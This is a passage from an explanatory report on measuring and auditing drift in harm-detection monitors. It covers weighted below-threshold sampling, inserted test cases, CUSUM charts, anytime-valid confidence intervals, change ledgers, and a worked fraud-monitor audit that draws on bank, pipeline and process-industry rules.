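|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 4,417 | 15.0 | 4 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 9,185 | 9.2 | 1 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Below 1.0 | 84,056 | 6.7 | 0 | 84 | 0 |

The weight is the number of cases in the band divided by the number reviewers sampled. The estimated total is 27 misses, close to the true figure of 31. Without the weights, five misses in 3,000 cases would give an estimate of about 163, because the reviewers deliberately looked where misses were common.

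A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only about one miss on average, compared with four or five in this design. The design reduces the standard error for the band just below the threshold from about 22 misses to 7. That band contains the extra misses from raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0, so the design is well suited to measuring drift. It helps much less with the total, reducing the standard error only from about 31 to 26. A single miss in the lowest band would add 84 to the estimated total.

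U.S. Bank sampled only near the threshold. Reviewers should also sample far below it, because a harmful case that the model doesn't recognise at all can have a very low score.

### Insert known test cases

A team can also put harmful-looking test cases into live operation without telling the reviewers. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. This tests every step from the event to the human response, including the effects of broken alarms and tired staff. If the monitor misses 15.9% of harmful cases and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the true alarms, the overall miss rate is about 24%, but a test on a frozen reference set would still give 15.9% because it measures only the monitor.

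Very obvious test cases are good for finding exclusions, because a working monitor should almost never miss one. If someone has excluded a tenth of all cases, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 obvious test cases placed at random will fall in the excluded part. The FAA's test flights after the Guam crash worked this way.

Inserted cases test only for harm that the testers thought of, and experienced reviewers may learn to recognise them. The cases can also disturb the monitor, because a test alarm may count towards a cap on alarms or mute a later alarm on the same account. If the monitor tunes itself, the team has to keep the test results out of the monitor's feedback.

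### Add up small errors with a CUSUM chart

Once a team has a steady supply of checked cases, it can track the error rate continuously. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a standard tool for detecting small, lasting changes. A simple version for misses is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is 1 if the monitor missed harmful test case t and 0 if it caught the case. The team sets k between the acceptable miss rate and the rate it wants to detect. The running example uses k = 0.25, which lies between the original miss rate of 15.9% and the later 30.9%. A miss adds 0.75 to the total and a catch subtracts 0.25, but the total never goes below zero, so a long good record can't cancel out later misses. The chart signals when the total reaches a limit, set to 4 here.

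| Test case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | caught | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| S | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 4.00 |

This is an unusually bad run. At the original miss rate, the chart would give a false signal about once every 1,000 test cases on average. On average, it would take about 430 test cases to signal a change after the first 0.1 step, and just under 50 after all five steps. A team that inserts ten test cases a week would detect the full change in about five weeks and get a false signal about every two years.

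Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, developed a CUSUM for models that predict probabilities. It tests whether events happen as often as the model predicts. The user first chooses a kind of miscalibration to look for, such as true odds that are twice the predicted odds. After each outcome, the chart adds

W = log(probability of the outcome if the model is miscalibrated in that way / probability if it is calibrated)

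If the model predicts a 10% chance of harm, doubling the odds gives 18.2%. A harmful outcome then adds log(18.2/10), or about 0.60, and a harmless one subtracts about 0.10. At each step, a computer simulates thousands of outcomes as if the predictions were correct and adjusts the limit to keep the chance of a false signal constant.

In simulations with one prediction per round, the chart gave a false signal after 234 rounds on average. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, it signaled after 37 rounds on average.

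Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished pictures of vehicles from animals. They left planes and birds out of its training. The chart gave no signal during 8,000 familiar pictures, then signalled after 47 pictures of planes and birds. In practice, new kinds of cases would probably arrive mixed with familiar ones, so detection would take longer. Two of the four charts they tried never signalled, because those two were designed to detect other kinds of miscalibration. A team that doesn't know what to expect should run several charts at once, though each adds some risk of false signals.

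Franck and colleagues advise against just recalibrating the model after a signal and carrying on, because this leaves the cause unknown. The model may have changed, for example, or it may be receiving cases it was never trained on.

### Why repeated checks need wider intervals

Many teams would rather watch a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the error rate, than a CUSUM. A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the team fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. If the team looks every week and acts the first time the interval excludes the approved rate, each look adds another chance of a false signal. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) gives an example in which repeated looks over 500 observations raised the chance of a false signal from the intended 10% to 70%.

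This is often called peeking. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) lists several remedies, including group sequential methods, which clinical trials commonly use. These methods traditionally require a plan for the interim checks, which is awkward for a monitor that may run for years.

With anytime-valid methods, the team can check as often as it likes and stop at any time. These methods produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals provide that guarantee only for each check separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) expresses the difference formally by moving "for all times" inside the probability statement.

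A simple way to keep confidence intervals valid over repeated checks is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all future checks. Check number t gets 5% / (t(t + 1)), so the first gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. By the twelfth check the share is 0.03%, and the interval has to extend about 3.6 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. Modern methods are more efficient, but they still need wider intervals than a single check would.

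Some confidence sequences rely on approximations that are accurate only with enough data. These sequences could be unreliable for rare misses, because a year of reviews may contain only a handful.

### Stretch a small number of human labels

Checking cases is expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

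error rate = rate on unlabelled cases according to the second model + (true rate on labelled cases − rate on those cases according to the second model)

Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 8% on 15,000 cases. On another 1,000 cases it estimates 7%, but humans find 10%. The second model is underestimating by 3 points, so the corrected estimate for the 15,000 cases is 11%. The full method also uses earlier data to adjust how much it relies on the second model.

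The method raises an alarm when a low estimate of the average error rate since deployment exceeds a high estimate of the original rate by more than a set tolerance. Its bound on the chance of a false alarm holds however bad the second model's labels are, because the human labels correct them, but better labels from that model make detection faster.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per round. In an image test, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at round 600. Their method raised an alarm at about round 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the human labels. A method that used no human labels never raised an alarm. In a question-answering test on a language model, the error rate passed the limit at round 280. Their method raised an alarm at about round 500, and the method that used only human labels did so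 at about round 530. The gains are modest, and the experiments generally allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many organisations would find too high.

To use this method on a safety monitor, a team needs human labels for a random sample of all cases, not just the alarms that reviewers have already checked. The method also tracks the average since deployment, which dilutes recent changes. If the miss rate is 15.9% for a year and then jumps to 30.9%, the average takes six months to rise by 5 points, even with perfect data. A CUSUM reacts faster because the good year doesn't offset the later misses.

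### Sequential tests within a single conversation

Sequential statistics can also help decide when to stop a language model partway through an answer. Schirmer and colleagues compared their fixed threshold with sequential tests, which accumulate evidence as the answer grows. On math problems, the sequential tests caught somewhat more wrong answers, but the fixed threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through. One of the sequential tests also exceeded its false-alarm target at the strictest settings.

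The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. Monitors using a checking model trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection. Monitors using a general-purpose checker caught less than 80% of those in conversations where testers were trying to provoke harmful answers. These tests measure how well a monitor works on cases like those used to calibrate it, so a team would still need one of the other methods to find out whether the monitor had drifted since calibration.

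### When the overall measure stays quiet

Some drift detectors avoid labels by testing whether incoming data look different. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *DriftGuard* how this can fail. They trained a model to detect toxic comments on earlier posts from a public collection and tested it on later ones. To measure overall change, they compared how often short sequences of characters appeared in the two periods. The difference was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30.

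Meanwhile, the share of all comments that were toxic and missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, exceeding the 0.5-point threshold for that measure. Attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or race, also became more common. A small but important group of comments had changed, with little effect on the language as a whole.

In a second test, the model moved to hate speech written to fool classifiers. The share of toxic comments it missed rose by 13 percentage points, but the overall measure reached only 0.28, just below its threshold. A threshold of 0.25 would have raised an alert in this test, but not in the first. Xin and colleagues describe the thresholds as operating choices they made themselves, so the results show that an overall measure can miss harmful drift, but not how often it will.

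Every test comment already had a label, so misses could be measured directly. In live use, a company would have to wait for reviews or use weaker signals, such as disagreement between models.

Xin and colleagues also updated the model with examples it was likely to get wrong. In the second test, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 71% to 85%. They reset its decision threshold at the same time, so the new examples may not explain the whole increase. Their comparison with randomly selected examples is also hard to interpret. The published rates imply that about 55% of test comments were toxic for one method and 43% for the other, although both should have used the same test set.

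### When an intervention prevents the harm

An alarm can look false because treatment prevented the illness it predicted. Suppose a hospital monitor flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 illnesses. Counting every flagged patient who stayed well as a false alarm gives 80 false alarms instead of 60. Staff might then raise the threshold because successful treatments were counted as false alarms.

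*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a hospital can solve this by monitoring only untreated patients. A simple average of their outcomes is misleading because untreated patients tend to have lower risk. The hospital should compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. This works if doctors base their decisions only on the prediction and other recorded facts included in the analysis. It can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

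In simulations, the method took much longer to raise an alarm when doctors relied too heavily on the model. If they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients were left to monitor. This caused a long delay when the model got worse mainly for high-risk patients, but little delay when it got worse for low-risk patients too. Frequent retraining also delayed alarms, by a median of 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, most runs raised no alarm, often because retraining had already fixed the problem.

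Another option is to choose treatments partly at random, where that is ethical, and to weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got, as with the below-threshold sample. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compared six monitoring procedures for a simulated model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital. Random treatment sped up detection in some situations and slowed it in others. Ignoring the effect of treatment was the fastest approach when the change affected everyone, but one of the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the model was overconfident about any group of patients.

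Banks and AI companies can often avoid the problem by judging the case instead of its consequences. A reviewer can decide whether a blocked request was for help building a weapon, even though nobody built one. A hospital can't do this as easily, because a patient's condition before treatment doesn't show what would have happened without it.

### When a reference set ages or leaks

A frozen reference set becomes less representative as attackers, customers and products change. The model in the vehicle test would have kept a stable score on a set without planes or birds. Replacing old cases with new ones makes the set more relevant but breaks the comparison with the baseline. The team can instead keep the original cases, add a separate, dated group each year, and run every version, including the baseline, on all the groups.

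Leakage makes a monitor look better than it is. Developers may add reference cases to the training data by mistake, or tune the monitor to the reference set without training on it. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions on 200 harmful cases and keep the one with the lowest miss rate. If the chance errors were independent, that version's measured miss rate would be nearly 5 percentage points below its true rate. The actual gap would be smaller, because versions tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, but it would grow as developers tried more versions.

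One defence is to limit how often developers see the results. Another is to compare the monitor's score on the reference set with its score on newly collected cases of the same kind. If the monitor does much better on the old cases, those cases have probably leaked or become outdated. The new cases may also be harder, so reviewers should look at the cases before blaming the developers.

### Separating drift in the monitor from change in the world

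A rising error rate doesn't show what caused it. In a 2022 study, Feng and colleagues applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicted nausea after surgery, using hospital records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The chart started climbing in May 2020 and signalled late that year, although the model hadn't changed. They suggest several possible reasons, including a new policy on anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of the virus itself.

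If the team has kept the baseline working, it can run both the old and current monitors on both old and new cases. Suppose the threshold in the running example has risen from 1.5 to 2.0, and attackers have become better at hiding, which has lowered the average score of harmful cases from 2.5 to 2.2.

| Miss rate | Old harmful cases | New harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, threshold 1.5 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
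| Current monitor, threshold 2.0 | 30.9% | 42.1% |

The miss rate has risen by 26.2 points. The higher threshold alone would have added 15.0 points, and the change in attackers alone would have added 8.3. The remaining 2.9 points arise because each change increases the effect of the other. Restoring the old threshold would bring the miss rate down to 24.2%, so the team would need a better score to get back to 15.9%.

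Reviewers have to label the old and new cases by the same rules, or a new definition of harm will look like drift. They can test their consistency by relabelling some old cases without seeing the original labels. The team should also distinguish the number of misses from the miss rate. If harmful cases become twice as common, the original monitor will miss 32 per 100,000 cases instead of 16, even though it still misses 15.9% of the harmful ones. The measure in *DriftGuard* can rise in the same way because it counts missed toxic comments as a share of all comments.

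Drift has more possible causes in language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, notes that it can come from users' prompts, the model, its search system and other tools, user feedback, or the policy on which requests to refuse. Running old and new versions side by side is harder when an outside supplier can change or withdraw the model, unless the team saved the baseline's answers. Xie adds that after an alarm, an organisation may have to suspend its earlier error-rate guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions.

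## How to design a periodic audit

The auditor uses the measurements from the previous section to work out what has changed since the baseline and the combined effect of those changes. Someone with enough authority then decides which changes stay. Rules for refineries, pipelines and banks already cover parts of this process.

### List the settings and find the baseline

The auditor starts with the list of settings described in the previous section. The list includes any setting that could, if changed on its own, stop a harmful case from reaching a reviewer. Some of these are outside the team's control, such as the version of a supplier's model, the format of incoming data, or a rule that closes old alarms when the queue gets too long. The auditor records each setting's current value and who can change it.

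ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and the closely related IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), cover alarms in refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, from exida, a consultancy that also sells auditing software, describes how an audit under these standards works. Engineers first justify every alarm by recording its cause, the consequence, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. The approved alarms and their thresholds go into a master list. The auditor compares this list with the live control system and looks for changes that bypassed the site's change-control procedure.

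Some software can restore the approved values automatically, which the industry calls enforcement. This stops unapproved changes from lasting, but it can also undo a sensible emergency fix that nobody has entered in the list. Comparing current values with the list also cannot show that an approved value was right. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) explains that ISA-18.2 sets requirements and leaves the methods to separate technical reports, one of which covers audits.

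The eCFR's *Control room management* requires similar checks by operators of American pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. Every month, operators must look for safety-related alarms that someone has switched off, and for readings that someone has replaced with a fixed value for longer than the work required. They must also verify the thresholds of their safety-related alarms at least once a calendar year, and no more than 15 months apart, and fix any deficiencies they find.

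Next, the auditor needs a baseline that still runs, because nobody can test a written description of the approved version on new cases. Whenever the team approves a version, it should archive the scoring model, settings and test results. If no fully tested version survives, the auditor can test the current monitor and use it as a provisional baseline. The next audit can then measure drift from that point, but any earlier drift will remain unknown.

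### Reconstruct the change ledger

Each entry in a change ledger should give the date, the person responsible, the old and new values, the reason, and the estimated effect on both false alarms and misses. Temporary changes also need an expiry date. Few teams will have all of this, so the auditor has to piece it together from software version histories, support tickets, minutes and emails. The effect on misses is the column most likely to be empty, because staff usually made the change to reduce false alarms and measured only that.

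Interviews also help because they can reveal changes that a version history would not record, such as the paper that controllers in Maryland taped over the speaker. The IEC standard includes interviews in its section on audits.

A spreadsheet makes a poor ledger. Changing a cell erases the previous value unless users keep a separate copy (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2016). The ledger should accept only new lines, so that a correction appears below the original entry instead of replacing it.

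The auditor can check whether the ledger is complete by applying every logged change to the baseline and running this rebuilt monitor alongside the live one. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the two should agree on every case, and any disagreement means that the ledger is wrong or that somebody made a change without logging it. This test doesn't require anyone to know which cases are harmful, so the auditor can use thousands of ordinary ones. If the monitor uses a language model, its output may vary for the same input, so the auditor should first run the live monitor twice on the same cases to see how much disagreement is normal.

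### Measure the changes separately and together

The combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two rules in a monitor catch the same tenth of harmful cases, and no other rule catches them. Turning off either rule alone causes no extra misses, because the other still catches those cases. The two estimates sum to zero, but turning off both rules raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points.

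If the auditor starts from the current monitor instead, turning either rule back on lowers the miss rate by 10 points, and those estimates add up to 20. To get the right total, the auditor has to compare the whole current monitor with the whole baseline, using the reference set and below-threshold samples from the previous section. For deciding whether to reverse a single change, the effect of removing it from the current monitor is still usually the better guide.

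British bank regulators ask for a similar comparison. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), covers the models that large British banks use for business decisions. When a bank makes an important change to a model, the PRA expects it to compare the model's output before and after the change with what actually happened. The same applies to changes that build up over time in models that recalibrate themselves.

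### Decide what happens to each change

The organisation can keep a change temporarily with a new expiry date, reverse it, or formally adopt it as part of the approved monitor. The decision should depend on whether the original reason still applies and whether another method would reduce false alarms as much with fewer misses. The organisation should normally reverse a change that nobody can explain, but only after a test, because other settings may now depend on it.

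The PRA's rules on "post-model adjustments" are a good guide for designing a periodic audit. These adjustments are corrections people make to a model's output when they think the model leaves something out. For example, a bank might add 10% to its predicted loan losses because the model uses data from before a recession. Banks have to justify each adjustment, decide in advance when to reduce or remove it, and set triggers for a review if it lasts too long. Someone independent has to check whether each adjustment is still relevant.

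Two of these expectations would be especially useful for safety monitors. The PRA expects banks to report results both with and without the adjustments. A monitoring team could likewise report each month how many alarms the baseline would have raised and how many the current monitor raised. The PRA also expects banks to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model is flawed. If staff have raised a threshold three times because of the same noisy data source, they should probably fix the source.

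Once the decisions are in place, the auditor tests the resulting monitor as a whole. If it passes, it becomes the new baseline, the running total resets to zero, and the team archives the old baseline for later comparisons.

### Rules to fix before the audit

The organisation should write the main rules before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people who dislike a result can argue for a different test.

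One of those rules is a cumulative limit that triggers an early audit. Each logged change, temporary or permanent, adds its estimated effect on the miss rate to a total. Increases and decreases both count as positive, as in the nuclear industry's 50 °F rule. If the organisation can tolerate an increase of 5 percentage points in the miss rate, it might set the trigger at 4. The gap allows for estimates that are too low and for changes whose combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects.

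Temporary changes also need expiry dates, which might have prevented the problem at Guam. A change that weakens the monitor should end automatically unless someone renews it and gives a reason. The system should warn staff a few days ahead, so that the return of many alarms doesn't surprise them. When a temporary change that makes the monitor stricter reaches its expiry date, the system should prompt staff to decide whether to keep it and leave it in place until they do, because ending it automatically would remove protection without anyone deciding to.

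The pass and fail criteria and the sample size must be chosen together. Suppose the monitor fails if the whole 95% interval for the increase in its miss rate is above 5 percentage points, and passes if the whole interval is below 5. Otherwise, the auditor collects more cases. If the true increase is 10 points and the current monitor catches nothing that the baseline missed, an audit with 100 harmful cases in the reference set would fail the monitor only about 30% of the time. With 400 cases, it would do so about 95% of the time.

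Only the auditor should have access to the individual cases in the reference set. Developers need to know only the overall result and the general type of any new misses.

Finally, the organisation has to decide who the auditor reports to. The PRA expects people who validate models to have enough standing to challenge the developers, and access to the board or its committees. It also expects banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements to give validators and developers separate reporting lines. Independence alone wouldn't have fixed U.S. Bank's monitoring, so the auditor should also report to someone who can pay for more reviewers or openly accept the misses.

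### A worked audit

A hypothetical online marketplace uses a monitor to spot fraudulent orders. The monitor checks 100,000 orders a month, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the scores follow the same curves as in the running example. The company approved the baseline in January with a threshold of 1.5. A year later, an auditor finds six changes in the ledger and estimates the effect of applying each one on its own to the baseline.

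| Month | Logged change | Reason | Extra frauds missed per month | False alarms avoided per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Raise the threshold by 0.1 | Backlog of alarms | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| April | Exclude long-established sellers | Few frauds found there | 0.8 | 1,330 |
| May | Subtract 0.1 from every score | Data error inflating the scores | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| July | Lower the threshold by 0.1 | A missed fraud | −2.3 | −1,390 |
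| September | Raise the threshold by 0.2 | Annual sale ("temporary") | 5.3 | 2,220 |
| November | Exclude orders under $10 | Little money at stake | 5.0 | 670 |

With a trigger at 4 percentage points, the company would have had to hold an early audit in May, when the total reached nearly 6.

Adding up the separate estimates gives about 14 extra misses a month and 5,230 fewer false alarms. When the auditor applies all six changes together, misses rise by 13.6 and false alarms fall by only 4,160. The two figures for misses are close by chance, because two errors roughly cancel. The separate estimates underestimate the misses added by successive threshold increases and overestimate those added by the exclusions, since the higher threshold would have missed some of the excluded frauds anyway. The summed reduction in false alarms is more than 1,000 too high, mainly because several changes remove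 the same false alarms.

For the main test, the auditor uses 400 frauds that cardholders reported to their banks, so the sample doesn't depend on what the monitor caught. The baseline misses 64 of them, the monitor rebuilt from the ledger misses 118, and the live monitor misses 130. The auditor looks at the 12 frauds that only the live monitor misses and finds that it scored each one 0.1 lower than the rebuilt monitor did. An update that the model's supplier installed in October caused the difference. Nobody logged it because the marketplace's staff hadn't made the change.

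The live monitor's miss rate on this set is 32.5%, compared with 16.0% for the baseline. The increase is 16.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 20, so the monitor clearly fails the 5-point criterion. The company then goes through the changes:

- The February and July changes cancel out, so the company closes both entries.
- It reverses the September increase because the sale is over.
- It also reverses the May correction. Engineers fixed the data error in August, and since then the correction has been lowering scores that were already right.
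- It removes the exclusion for orders under $10. Raising the threshold to avoid the same 670 false alarms would have cost only 1.3 extra misses a month instead of 5.0.
- It formally adopts the exclusion for long-established sellers, because getting the same reduction from the threshold would have cost 2.9 extra misses instead of 0.8.
- It can't undo the supplier's update, so it lowers the threshold to 1.4 to compensate.

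The evidence for adopting the sellers' exclusion is thin, since only 4 of the 400 frauds came from those sellers. Their true share of fraud could be as high as about 2.5%. Even then, the exclusion would cause about 2.1 extra misses, which is better than raising the threshold. But criminals may learn to take over established accounts, so the company asks the auditor to recheck the exclusion at the next audit.

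The corrected monitor misses 16.7% of frauds, close to the original rate, but it raises about 5,340 false alarms a month instead of 2,010. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 560 more hours of work a month to catch 16 more frauds, or 35 hours per fraud. At $40 an hour, each additional fraud caught costs $1,400, which is worth paying if a missed fraud costs the company $5,000.

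If the company can't find the reviewers, it could still reduce the miss rate from 32.5% to about 30% by removing the exclusion for small orders and raising the threshold until false alarms are back at 2,010. A senior manager should then have to approve the new miss rate in writing, with the original 15.9% shown next to it.

### How often to audit

The right interval depends on how fast the monitor drifts and what the extra misses cost. Suppose an audit costs A and removes all the drift, misses grow by r per month for every month that passes, and each extra miss has a net cost of c. With an audit every T months, the number of extra misses per month climbs from 0 to rT and averages half of that. The average monthly cost is

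A/T + c·r·T/2

Frequent audits make the first term large, and infrequent ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2A / (c·r))

At the marketplace, the miss rate rose by about 16.6 points in 12 months, so r is about 1.4 frauds a month. A missed fraud costs $5,000, but catching it takes $1,400 of reviewers' time, so the net cost of missing it is $3,600. If an audit costs $40,000, the best interval is about four months.

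| Interval | Audit cost per month | Cost of extra misses per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $40,000 | $2,500 | $42,500 |
| 4 months | $10,000 | $10,100 | $20,100 |
| 12 months | $3,300 | $30,200 | $33,600 |

Because of the square root, a monitor that drifts four times as fast needs audits only twice as often. If each miss cost 1,000 times as much, the best interval would be about four days. A full audit that often isn't realistic, so for harm that serious the team has to test every change before it goes live and monitor the results continuously.

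The formula assumes steady drift, but real monitors often change in jumps. The cumulative limit helps with large logged changes, and an automatic comparison of settings can find some of the unlogged ones. This comparison takes much less work than a full audit, so a team can run it much more often. The pipeline rule follows this pattern, with monthly checks for disabled alarms and yearly checks of the thresholds.

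A team that has never done an audit doesn't know r, so it should hold the first two audits fairly close together and use the results to set the interval between later ones.

### What the bank rules leave out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. It also recommends looking at the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. The guidance is written mainly for American banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In April 2026, it replaced the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering.

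The guidance is voluntary. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is also less specific about separate reporting lines than the PRA's principles are, and it says that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its staff. The U.S. Bank case suggests that rigour and organisation are hard to separate, since a manager who validates his own system has little reason to be rigorous.

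The definition of a model leaves a bigger gap. The American guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This could exclude some of the simple rules banks use to flag suspicious payments. The PRA expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of its principles to complex rules that matter to important decisions, even if they don't count as models. The American guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including these. For now, the guidance leaves banks to decide on suitable controls.

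The British principles have applied since May 2024, but only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, clarified that meeting the principles isn't a condition of getting that permission.

Neither regulator gives figures on how many problems these reviews find or prevent. The nearest evidence is the FAA's recheck after the Guam crash, which apparently missed the incorrect threshold at Houston. This suggests that even a national check of every site can miss an error in a single setting, though the results of a routine audit may differ.

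### Objections

Staff may worry that audits will slow down urgent fixes. If a faulty update suddenly produces 10,000 false alarms a day, staff should be able to silence them immediately, without waiting for a committee, as long as they log the change and it expires within, say, two weeks. The American bank guidance takes a similar approach to new models. It accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, and suggests telling users about the model's limitations, restricting its use or watching its performance more closely. Two weeks of weaker monitoring can still do harm, so very large changes should need a second person's approval even in an emergency.

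People will also adapt to the audit. They may lower the threshold shortly before the auditor arrives and raise it again afterwards. The auditor can check for this by reconstructing the settings from several random dates since the last audit. People may also understate the effect of each change to stay below the cumulative limit, so the auditor can re-estimate a few changes and compare the results with the ledger. A team whose estimates are consistently too low should have a lower limit. Keeping the reference set private and adding new cases every year makes it harder to tune the monitor to the test.

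Setting a new baseline can turn drift into the accepted standard, as happened when U.S. Bank replaced its cap with score thresholds. If each audit allowed an increase of up to 5 percentage points over the previous baseline, the monitor could pass three audits while its miss rate rose from 15.9% to 30.9%. The company should keep the first baseline for comparison, as in the medical simulations, and set a second limit on the total increase since then. If that limit were 10 points, the monitor would fail the third audit.

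An audit can't use the original baseline forever, because definitions of harm change and old software stops working. When the organisation has to replace it, someone senior should approve the new baseline and record how the miss rate has changed up to that point. This won't prevent that person from accepting too many misses, but it will show who accepted them and how many there were.

An audit can also repeat the mistake in the funnel experiment. Suppose a monitor hasn't changed, and each year an auditor tests it on 50 new harmful cases and moves the threshold to bring the measured miss rate back to 15.9%. The measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a typical audit would move the threshold by about 0.2 because of sampling error alone, as much as the marketplace's September increase. With 400 cases, the typical move would still be almost 0.1. The auditor should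 leave the threshold alone unless the monitor clearly fails. Even then, it's better to reverse the specific change that caused the problem than to adjust the threshold until the measured miss rate looks right.
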